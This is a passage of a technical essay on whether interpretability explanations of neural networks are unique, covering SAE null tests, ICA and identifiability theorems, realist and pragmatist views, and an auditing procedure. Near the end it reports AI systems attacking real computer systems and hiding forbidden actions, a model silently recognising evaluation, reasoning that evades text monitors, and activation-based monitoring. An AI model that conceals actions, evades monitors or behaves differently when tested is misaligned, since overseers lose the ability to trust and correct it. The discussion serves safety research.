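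The choice of null model determines what a significant result means. In the location experiment, the random networks kept Pythia's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe on the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained network's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so the trained layers do add something. If the word vectors had also been random, the gap would probably have been larger, but part of it would have come from information in the trained vectors rather than from the layers.

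### Random transformers and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

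In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They worked only at chance level for a control in which each word got a new random vector each time it appeared. So SAEs can find features that people can describe even in an untrained network, but only if each word's vector stays consistent.

Another measure did separate trained models from random ones. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random models mostly responded to one or a few. A description like "active on the word Tuesday" can be accurate even for a random network. A null test therefore needs a score that measures something training should produce.

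Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model as it was. In some of their SAEs, the dictionary or the encoder kept its random starting values. In others, each feature had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, the partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

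| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Partly" matters here because a similarity of 0.8 still lets training determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length, and the rest of the SAE can adapt freely. High scores on these tests are poor evidence that training has found the features the model uses, but the results don't prove that ordinary SAE features are meaningless.

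The same team also used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, three SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them recovered only three features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the data was sufficient to find them, and the other designs did not fail because of non-identification. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

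### Passing the test without being unique

A null test compares an explanation with chance, not with rival explanations. In the earlier network that computes A OR B, circuits {A} and {B} both reproduce the ordinary output without error. If none of 100 random networks contains a single-node circuit that does as well, {A} and {B} both have a p-value of 1/101, the lowest possible with 100 random networks.

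The same is true of the two GPT-2 circuits that scored 100% on the name task, since any null test based on that score would accept both or reject both. Adding more random networks to the test would not help, because only further tests of the trained network can distinguish such competing explanations.

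## Which assumptions make a decomposition unique?

When two explanations do equally well on every available test, we can choose between them only by making an assumption. Statisticians faced a simpler version of this problem long before anyone tried to interpret a language model. They wanted to recover hidden sources from recorded mixtures of them. The assumptions that make this possible are known fairly exactly, and some of the results now extend to neural networks.

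### The rotation problem

Suppose each data vector x is a mixture As of hidden sources s, and the researcher knows neither the matrix A nor the sources. The sources are independent and Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), with mean 0 and variance 1. For any rotation Q,

x = As = (AQᵀ)(Qs), because QᵀQ = I

covariance of Qs = Q·I·Qᵀ = I

The first line shows that the rotated sources Qs, mixed by AQᵀ, produce the same data. The second line shows that the rotated sources are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian. Both descriptions satisfy every assumption, so they are observationally equivalent.

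Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids the problem by assuming that the sources are not Gaussian. If two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, their joint values are the four corners of a square. A rotation by 45° moves the corners onto the axes, to (√2, 0), (0, √2) and their opposites. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated with variance 1, but they are no longer independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is 0. Only rotations by multiples of 90° preserve independence, and these only swap the sources or flip their signs.

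The data determine the sources up to order, sign and scale whenever A is invertible, the sources are independent, and at most one is Gaussian. Sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts, so ICA programs search for the least Gaussian components. In the example, the average fourth power is 1 for a source, 2 for an equal mix of the two sources, and 3 for a Gaussian with the same variance.

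A researcher can partly check these assumptions. If no rotation produces independent components, the assumptions are false. But finding independent components does not show that the mixture was linear.

### Non-linear mixtures

If the mixture can be any invertible function, dropping the Gaussian assumption no longer helps. Locatello and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's colour. For any two or more independent sources with a probability density, they showed that infinitely many invertible maps turn the sources into new ones with the same joint distribution, where each new source depends on all the old ones. The construction has three steps:

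1. Stretch each source separately until it is Gaussian.
2. Rotate, which leaves independent Gaussians independent.
3. Undo the stretching.

A flexible enough model can undo the map inside its mixing function, so both sets of sources fit the data equally well. The theorem doesn't rule out identifying the sources under further assumptions about them or the mixture.

One option is to assume that the mixture nearly preserves distances, as Nelson and colleagues do in their paper on statistical and structural identifiability. An autoencoder then recovers the sources up to a rotation and a small error, provided it reconstructs the data perfectly and its decoder also nearly preserves distances. ICA removes the rotation if the sources are independent and not Gaussian. On four image datasets, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised the average score for whether each coordinate tracks a single factor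 from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the true factors to select the models. Without the true factors, nobody can check whether the real mixture nearly preserves distances.

Observing an additional variable can also make a decomposition unique. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) add an auxiliary variable u, such as the time or class of each example. They assume that the n sources are independent given u, that each has a distribution from a standard family with k parameters that depend on u, and that different sources never produce the same noise-free data. The variable u must also take at least nk + 1 values that change the parameters in linearly independent ways. For Gaussian sources whose mean and variance both change with u, k is 2, so u needs at least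 2n + 1 such values. Under these assumptions, the data determine the sources' summary statistics up to a linear map. If k is at least 2 and some smoothness conditions hold, the data determine the sources themselves, up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

An example with two linearly mixed Gaussian sources shows why u helps. Suppose both sources have variance 1 at one value of u, and variances 4 and 1 at another. A 45° rotation is undetectable at the first value, but at the second it gives the new sources a covariance of −1.5, so they are no longer independent. A researcher can count the values of u and see whether the data change with it. It is much harder to check whether the hidden sources are independent at each value of u, though a poor fit would be evidence against it.

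### Identifying some concepts but not others

These theorems give no guarantee if a condition fails for even one source. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves a guarantee that can hold for some concepts even when it fails for others. The data are an unknown smooth, invertible function of hidden concepts, and the researcher observes which classes each example belongs to. In the paper's illustration, the class "shark" involves the concepts predator, sleek body and ocean, while "turtle" involves ocean and shell.

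Comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each class from all the concepts in the other. The recovered variable for shell does not depend on any shark concept. The recovered variables for predator and sleek body do not depend on ocean or shell, but each may still mix predator with sleek body.

Zheng and colleagues require "structural diversity" to separate every concept that varies between classes. For each concept, some class must have it, and a group of other classes must lack it but together have all the remaining concepts. Suppose the only classes are sharks, which are sleek predators, and turtles, which have shells. Shell meets the condition, but predator doesn't, because turtles also lack sleek bodies. Predator would meet it if we added a class of harmless, sleek fish. If several dog breeds share all their concepts, comparing the breeds can't separate those concepts.

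The theorem assumes a form of sparsity, in which the fitted model uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true process does. The proof also takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, which is awkward for labels like "shark" that are either present or absent. The theorem does not require a fixed number of classes or a particular family of distributions.

If the other conditions hold, structural diversity is unusually easy to check, because Zheng and colleagues prove that the data then determine which classes have which concepts. The other conditions concern the hidden process, so researchers can't verify them directly.

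### Does a trained network recover the hidden variables?

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a network trained to predict labels will represent the hidden variables behind them. They assume that the labels' log-odds depend linearly on these variables, through n′ independent combinations of them. If the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions, every optimal network represents those combinations linearly. With fewer dimensions, the optimal representation is generally non-linear. In simulations with n′ = 8, flexible encoders beat linear ones at 2, 4 and 6 dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at 8 and 10.

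The linearity comes partly from the assumption. If the log-odds depended on the cubes of the variables, the same theorem would recover the cubes.

Even if a network recovers the hidden variables linearly, each neuron can still mix several of them. To exclude this, Zhou and Klindt assume that the hidden variables are non-negative and exponentially distributed, and that the network has exactly one neuron per variable. They also assume that the activations are non-negative, have a fixed variance and minimize energy, meaning the average squared activation. For two exponential variables with mean 1, a neuron that copies one variable has an energy of 2, while a neuron that mixes both equally with the same variance has an energy of 3, so minimizing energy favors copying. Zhou and Klindt also prove that mixing can be excluded by assuming sparse variables and the spark condition used for sparse autoencoders.

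Researchers can check whether a real model's activations are non-negative, and in a transformer's residual stream some are negative. They also know the number of dimensions, but nobody knows n′ for natural language.

### What equivalent language models share

For the last step of a language model, there is a result that doesn't mention hidden variables at all. The network turns a text x into a final vector f(x) with d numbers, and each token y has an output vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so for any two tokens

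log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose another model, with vectors f̃ and g̃ of the same length, gives the same probabilities for every text. Choose d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L̃ be the matching matrix for the other model. Then

Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x), so f(x) = M·f̃(x) with M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ

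The same matrix M works for every text. It is invertible if the final vectors f(x) also span all d dimensions. The two spanning requirements form the diversity condition. Roeder, Metz and Kingma published the result in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021).

A researcher can easily check diversity by computing the rank of the token differences from the weights and the rank of the final vectors from a sample of texts. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it has more than enough tokens to satisfy the condition.

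A claim about the final vectors follows from a model's behaviour only if it remains true after any invertible linear map is applied to them. For example, mapping (a, b) to (a + b, b) changes the first coordinate from a to a + b, but a linear classifier can still recover a by subtracting the second coordinate from the first.

| Claim about the final vectors | Does it hold in every equivalent model? |
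| --- | --- |
| A linear classifier can read a certain concept | Yes, with different weights |
| The difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" | Yes |
| Adding some vector makes one token more likely relative to another | Yes, with a different vector |
| A single coordinate tracks a single concept | No |
| Two concept directions are perpendicular | No |
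| One text is the nearest neighbour of another | No |

Claims of the last three kinds can still be true of a particular model, and anyone with its weights can check them. But they don't follow from the model's outputs, so a retrained copy may not share them. Sparse codes are an intermediate case. If f = Dz exactly, then Mf = (MD)z with the same code z. But M changes the reconstruction errors and the angles between features, so a sparse autoencoder trained on each model could still learn a different dictionary.

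*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Two models then give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that affect the output. The remaining parts can differ in any way, even non-linearly. A linear property that lies entirely in the parts that affect the output holds either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none of them.

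Marconato and colleagues also note that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the directions with the most variation, even though large distortions in the irrelevant parts could hide them. They suggest that diversity may hold in these models, or that something else about training favours solutions without such distortions.

These results cover only the final vectors, but most circuits and features that researchers study are in earlier layers. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers by assuming that the rest of the network stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If two such models have the same outputs, their earlier activations match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This error grows quickly with L, and the square root is already 0.14 when L = 0.01. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge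 that the assumption is hard to test.

### Models that almost agree

Independently trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nelson and colleagues compared two Pythia-160M models that differed only in their training run. The average mismatch between their representations, as a fraction of their overall spread, was 0.219 after reordering the coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation and 0.131 after the best linear map. ICA, fitted to each model separately, reduced the mismatch from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the reduction from the best rotation. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment excellent, but it leaves 60% of the mismatch that remained after reordering.

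Whether near agreement is enough depends on how we measure it. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the differences in log-probability, giving very little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose two image classifiers both give "truck" a probability of 0.9998. One gives "ship" 0.00019 and "horse" 0.00001, and the other swaps those two values. Their KL divergence is only 0.0005, but their log-probabilities for ship and horse each differ by 2.9, and the final vectors depend on those log-probabilities.

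Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. They constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as they lengthened the output vectors, while the linear similarity of the final vectors stayed near 0 on a scale up to 1. They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors. Two of these classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a similarity of only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. This is evidence only about models with similar accuracy, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, too large for their probabilities to be nearly the same.

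A different measure does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the logits, the scores f(x)·g(y), after centring them to average zero across tokens. If D² is the average squared distance between two models' logits, then

linear similarity ≥ 1 − D² / (d·μ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the d directions they occupy. Anyone who can run both models can estimate each term. A small KL divergence also limits D², but only if no token's probability falls below some τ, and the limit is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

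This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. On a dataset of bird images, students trained to minimise the KL divergence predicted the species well, but linear probes on the students' final vectors could recover the birds' attributes only slightly better than chance. Students trained on logits kept much more of this information. For one version, the probes were about 17 points less accurate on the student than on the teacher. The logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the difference may be partly due to more successful training rather than the choice of measure. Still, a probe that works on a teacher may fail on a student that behaves much the same way.

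### The range of the inputs

The linear result assumes agreement on every text, and the diversity assumption requires varied texts. Real data cover a narrower range, which alone can make a decomposition ambiguous. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) studies models that predict a time series as a sum of contributions, one from each input. Positive factors called gates multiply each contribution, so one input can strengthen or weaken another's effect. For example, temperature might change how strongly nitrogen dioxide affects ozone.

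Suppose a contribution has the gates exp(a·x1) and exp(b·x2), up to constants that set each gate's average to 1, and x2 equals 2·x1 in all the data, as in the earlier regression example. The product of the gates is then proportional to exp((a + 2b)·x1), so the data determine a + 2b but not a or b separately.

Kuskova and colleagues prove that the contributions and gates are unique under three main conditions. Each gate must average 1. The contributions must be separable, as they are, for instance, when the inputs are independent and no input appears in two contributions. The inputs must also fill a full-dimensional region, so that every combination of values within their ranges can occur.

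A researcher can partly check the last condition before fitting anything. From the eigenvalues λ of the inputs' covariance matrix, they compute

effective rank = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For two inputs with equal variances, this is 2 if they are uncorrelated, 1.1 if their correlation is 0.9, and 1 if they always move together. In simulations with 25,000 observations, the method never found the right gates in ten attempts when the correlation was 0.99 or more.

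A high effective rank is not enough. If x1 is symmetric around 0 and x2 is its square, the two are uncorrelated, yet they lie on a curve. Kuskova and colleagues therefore also fit the model twice with different seeds. For air pollution in Beijing, temperature came out as the strongest gate on the link from nitrogen dioxide to ozone at all four sites, with effective ranks just above 4. For economic development data, the effective rank was even higher, at 4.47, but the strongest gate was investment in one run and trade openness in the other. They conclude only that the data offer no evidence of a strong, reproducible interaction. As with sparse autoencoders, agreement between runs does not prove that the model has recovered the true gates, and nobody knows the true gates in the Beijing data.

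A language model's activations also occupy only part of the available space, so two decompositions can agree on ordinary text but differ elsewhere in that space. Interventions can distinguish between them, but the results may describe behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

### Fixing the decomposition in training

Instead of looking for assumptions that an existing model happens to satisfy, developers can train a model to satisfy them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then inserted a concept module between the transformer and its output layer, so that the score of each possible token y is a sum:

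score(y) = Σ contribution of concept c to y + residual(y)

The sum is exact, and the residual holds whatever the concepts don't account for. Developers can amplify or suppress a concept by changing its value. The model also learned to fill in masked tokens, so masking part of the input to measure its importance doesn't take the model outside its training conditions.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects differences in data and training as well as the performance lost by using concepts. A better comparison comes from smaller models trained with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues report that the module, which makes up 4% of the parameters, caused a small shift in the scaling trends that did not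 grow as the models got larger.

This method imposes a decomposition and trains the network to use it. The concept values are part of the computation, so how much "sports" contributed to a score is a fact about the model, which researchers can check by changing the value and observing the output. The list of concepts is still a choice. A different list would have produced a different model with different explanations, and both sets of explanations could be correct.

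Even with a fixed list of concepts, two training runs could attribute the same answer to different concepts. With 33,000 concept directions and probably only a few thousand dimensions, many combinations of concepts could produce the same final vector. The labelled training examples determine which combination the model learns, so they play much the same role as the auxiliary variable in non-linear ICA.

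The labels may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. The decomposition would measure its contribution to the output correctly, but its name would be misleading. Researchers can look for such leakage by testing what else each concept value predicts, but only for properties they think of. The transformer below the module remains as opaque as any other, so the decomposition shows which concepts produced a score but not how the network computed their values.

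## Does an explanation have to be unique to be useful?

When developers build a decomposition into a model, they know which description it uses, but most networks have none built in, and the assumptions that would make a description unique are hard to check. How much uniqueness matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Pragmatists want to predict and control the model, while realists want to know the algorithm it runs. Pluralists accept several explanations that serve different purposes or describe the network at different levels of detail.

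### The realist case

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network has a definite internal structure for explanations to describe. The network performs well on inputs it has never received, so training must have captured regularities in the data and stored them in that structure. They call an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of this structure the "ur-explanation". An explanation is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results closely match the network's activations at each layer, which is a stricter test than matching the outputs. For example, two programs may sort every list correctly, one by merging short lists and the other by swapping neighbours, but a description of merging is explanatorily faithful only to the first.

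The difference matters mainly because the algorithm determines what the network outputs on untested inputs. For example, a network that adds and one that has memorised a table of sums can give the same answers on every test input but different answers on other inputs.

But the definition doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. A full copy of the network matches every activation, but nobody can read it. Shortening it requires deciding which mismatches are acceptable, and two shortened versions can be equally good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that realism depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn.

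Some recent evidence supports the conjecture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its readable parts. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. If this holds up, researchers can avoid one source of non-uniqueness, because neurons are already part of the network, whereas the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its random seed. But Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". A list of what each neuron does also does not yet describe the algorithm they carry out together.

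Even when the parts of a network are readable, the connections between them can mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program. One obstacle is that many features share a limited number of dimensions, so a large weight can connect two features that never interact on real data. A realist has to decide whether such a weight is part of the algorithm. The weight makes no difference on ordinary text, but it could matter on an unusual input that activates both features.

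### Equal predictions in physics

Philosophers of science call a choice between theories underdetermined when the evidence does not settle it. Sometimes the rival theories turn out to be translations of each other. Physicists can describe a mass m on a spring of stiffness k in two ways. Lagrangian mechanics uses the position x and the velocity v:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The rate of change of ∂L/∂v equals ∂L/∂x, so m·dv/dt = −kx

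Hamiltonian mechanics uses the position and the momentum p:

H = p²/(2m) + ½kx²

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx

Substituting p = mv into the Hamiltonian equations gives the Lagrangian one, so the two descriptions always predict the same motion for the spring, including after somebody pushes the mass. Philosophers still dispute whether they attribute the same structure to the world, but an engineer can use either.

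Other rival explanations contradict each other, but no experiment can tell them apart. Newton assumed that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. Assuming instead that it drifts at a constant 10 km/s would contradict him, but his laws predict the same result for every mechanical experiment under either assumption.

If two explanations of a neural network imply different outputs after a change to its activations, researchers can usually test them by making the change and observing the output.

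### Compatible and contradictory explanations

This suggests a practical test for disagreements. Choose a change to the input or the activations and work out what each explanation implies. The explanations contradict each other if they imply different results for the same change. The earlier network that adds a, b and c with two neurons provides examples:

| Two explanations | Relation | Reason |
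| --- | --- | --- |
| "It adds three numbers" and "It adds a and b, then c" | Compatible: two levels of detail | The shorter explanation implies nothing about intermediate results |
| One in terms of s = a + b and c, one in terms of the neurons h1 and h2 | Compatible: two vocabularies | Setting s to 9 and c to 3 is the same as setting the neurons to 7.8 and 5.4 |
| "This direction holds a + b" and "This direction holds b + c" | Contradictory | Copying its value from the input (4, 5, 2) to (1, 2, 3) should give 12 on one account and 8 on the other |

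To predict the effect of changing s, we also have to specify what stays fixed. The sum s and the output o = s + c describe the two neurons just as completely as s and c do. If we raise s by 6 and hold c fixed, the output rises by 6. If we hold o fixed instead, c falls by 6 and the output doesn't change. Two researchers could therefore report different effects of "changing only s" without disagreeing about the network.

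Accepting more than one explanation works well when the explanations are compatible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. A complete account of one level does not replace accounts of the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also quote a maxim that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

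If two explanations contradict each other about a particular change, at least one of them is wrong, so pluralism does not justify keeping both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore lets researchers define the task as they like, but holds that once they have, which explanation has the lowest error is a matter of fact, although several may tie. Méloux and colleagues add that people prefer one coherent account partly for psychological reasons, such as a desire for a definite conclusion. That preference is not evidence that a unique account exists.

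### What simplicity can and cannot settle

When several explanations fit, scientists often appeal to explanatory virtues such as simplicity, breadth and ease of testing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for interpretability. *The Dead Salmons* treats virtues as assumptions that either rule out some explanations or make them less probable from the start. If a researcher initially considers the simpler of two explanations four times as probable, and both predict exactly the same data, the odds will still be four to one after a million observations, because the preference comes entirely from the researcher's assumption.

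Simplicity cannot help us choose between two explanations that differ only by exchanging parts that play the same role. Suppose a network makes three copies of an input and outputs 1 if at least two copies are 1. We test a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. A circuit containing any two copies passes, but a circuit containing only one fails, so three circuits tie for smallest: {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}.

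No other virtue would break the tie, provided it treats the copies alike. Let S(e, N) be the score that some rule gives to explanation e of network N, and let π exchange two of the copies. Treating the copies alike means that exchanging them in both the explanation and the network leaves the score unchanged:

S(πe, πN) = S(e, N)

The exchange does not alter this network, so πN = N, and therefore

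S(πe, N) = S(e, N)

Swapping copies 2 and 3 turns the circuit {1,2} into {1,3}, so the two must have equal scores. The same holds for the other pairs, and for the two single-node circuits in the earlier two-pathway example. A rule can single out an explanation only if every such swap leaves it unchanged, as with "any two of the three copies are enough".

Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicates. If one of two near-duplicates has a slightly larger weight, a rule may pick a circuit that includes it. That difference hardly affects the network's behaviour, and a little more training could reverse the choice.

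Simplicity does help when a complicated explanation fits accidents of the sample. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation lets someone reproduce many observations from a short description. Suppose two explanations predict whether a model will refuse a prompt (the numbers are invented). The short one takes 50 bits to write down and is wrong on 3% of prompts, while the long one takes 200 bits and is wrong on 0.5%. To reproduce all the model's answers, we also have to list the exceptions, at about log₂(n) bits each for n prompts:

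| Prompts | Total for the short explanation | Total for the long explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 50 + 6 × 7.6 ≈ 96 bits | 200 + 1 × 7.6 ≈ 208 bits |
| 1,000 | 50 + 30 × 10 ≈ 350 bits | 200 + 5 × 10 ≈ 250 bits |

The long explanation avoids too few errors to justify its length with 200 prompts, but enough with 1,000. Because this rule weighs simplicity against fit, more evidence can overturn an initial preference for the shorter explanation. That can't happen when two explanations fit every observation equally well.

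The totals also depend on the vocabulary. The adding network's output is s + c in one description and 1.4·h1 + 0.2·h2 in another, and the first is shorter only for someone who already has names for s and c. Not every compression is an explanation, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

### Useful for which inputs?

Pragmatists can reply that people rarely need to settle such ties. Defenders of distributed alignment search made a similar point in the dispute over dormant pathways, arguing that an intervention with a reliable effect gives people control, whichever pathway it uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well.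 The team now measures progress by results on test tasks that stand in for those problems. Such tests are attractive because they can expose a method that produces only convincing stories.

Natural language autoencoders show how much a method can achieve without guaranteeing a unique explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction. If the first model swapped the words "red" and "blue" everywhere and the second swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good but the descriptions would be false. Both models start as copies of the model being studied, which makes swaps like this less likely but does not rule them out.

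The descriptions have still been useful. They helped auditors find cases, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention it. The team checked these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines.

An explanation that is useful on one set of inputs may not be useful on another, though. Suppose one explanation is that a model refuses prompts that mention explosives, and a rival explanation is that it refuses prompts that ask how to hurt people. In the test set, nearly every prompt that mentions explosives also asks how to hurt people, and vice versa, and each explanation predicts 98% of the model's responses. A company wants to offer the model to historians, and 30% of their prompts mention explosives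 without asking how to hurt anyone. The company should retrain the model before release if the first explanation is correct, because the model would refuse those prompts, but it doesn't need to if the rival explanation is correct.

The two explanations disagree on at least 30% of the historians' prompts. Exactly one is right in each disagreement, so at least one explanation is wrong on at least 15% of all the prompts. The company can work this out from the explanations before running the model. It can then run the model on some of the disputed prompts to find out which explanation fails.

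A claim that an explanation is useful must therefore state the range where it applies, such as "predicts 98% of refusals and answers on prompts like those in the test set". As that range grows to include new inputs and more interventions, fewer explanations remain useful throughout it, and the pragmatist's requirements become closer to the realist's. *The Dead Salmons* argues that realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm before they can claim to have found it. A pragmatist can stop earlier, once the explanation covers its intended uses.

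A pragmatic test also needs a proper comparison. *The Dead Salmons* warns that a benchmark of usefulness can reward spurious findings if nobody runs the same method on a null model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler tools on a metric, they may abandon work that produces understanding. That is a reasonable concern about funding and attention, but it does not show that understanding requires a unique explanation.

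### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team recently made a practical choice of this kind. For years, it mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

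The post, published on 3 December, gives several reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has become practical. Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

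These reasons concern urgency and feasibility, so the change is not evidence that networks lack a unique explanation. The new tasks also differ in how much they depend on having a unique explanation. A monitor needs to flag the right cases, so two monitors built on incompatible theories are equally good if they flag the same cases among all the inputs they will receive.

An investigation needs to find more than one sufficient cause if there are several. Suppose a model attacked a real system after being told to focus on winning and that the system was simulated, and either instruction alone would have led to the attack. As with the two pathways, an investigator who removed one instruction at a time might wrongly conclude that neither caused the attack. If a public report named only one, developers who removed it would not prevent the attack, because the other would still lead to it.

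The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models. An explanation used for this has to hold for models and situations that nobody can test yet, so researchers cannot test the cases where two rival explanations disagree to find out which is wrong.

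## What should an auditor conclude when several explanations fit equally well?

Auditors check claims about a model for people who will act on the answer, such as regulators or a company's board, and their report may be due before anyone has found a test that can distinguish between the rival explanations. They can still report what the evidence establishes, as long as they keep it separate from what they have assumed.

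### A procedure in six steps

1. State the claim and its estimand.
2. List the assumptions that the conclusion needs.
3. Search for rival explanations that pass the same tests.
4. Report what all the surviving explanations agree on.
5. Give a range for what they dispute.
6. Choose the next test where their predictions differ most.

Steps 1 and 2 come from published proposals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare their task, report the remaining error and uncertainty, and compare the result with null models. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask for a numbered list of assumptions. Steps 4 and 5 adapt Manski's bounds. Rudin and colleagues suggest a similar approach for sets of good models, for example finding the highest and lowest predictions those models make for one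 person. Steps 3 and 6, and the use of ranges for rival explanations of a single model, are inferences from identification theory.

Molinari describes starting with the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one changes the range of possible answers. Sensitivity analysis instead starts from a model that gives a single answer and relaxes its most doubtful assumptions. Molinari's approach suits an audit better because readers see the full range before they see what narrows it.

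### Three explanations of a credit model

Suppose a bank's model scores each loan applicant from 0 to 1, and the bank approves applicants who score 0.50 or more (all numbers are invented). By law, the model's reliance on nationality must be below 0.05. The estimand is how much a foreign applicant's score would rise if only the nationality field were changed to "citizen".

The auditor has records of past applications and their scores but can't yet run the model. In the records, every citizen showed an identity card and every foreigner showed a passport. Foreigners scored 0.20 lower than citizens whose applications were otherwise the same. Three explanations reproduce every recorded score:

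| Explanation | Points lost for showing a passport | Points lost for nationality (the reliance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Under all three explanations, the two fields together put foreigners at a disadvantage of 0.20, so the auditor can report that as a finding. The effect of nationality alone differs between them, ranging from 0.00 to 0.20. The model complies with the limit if A is right and breaks it if B or C is right, so the auditor cannot certify compliance or find a breach.

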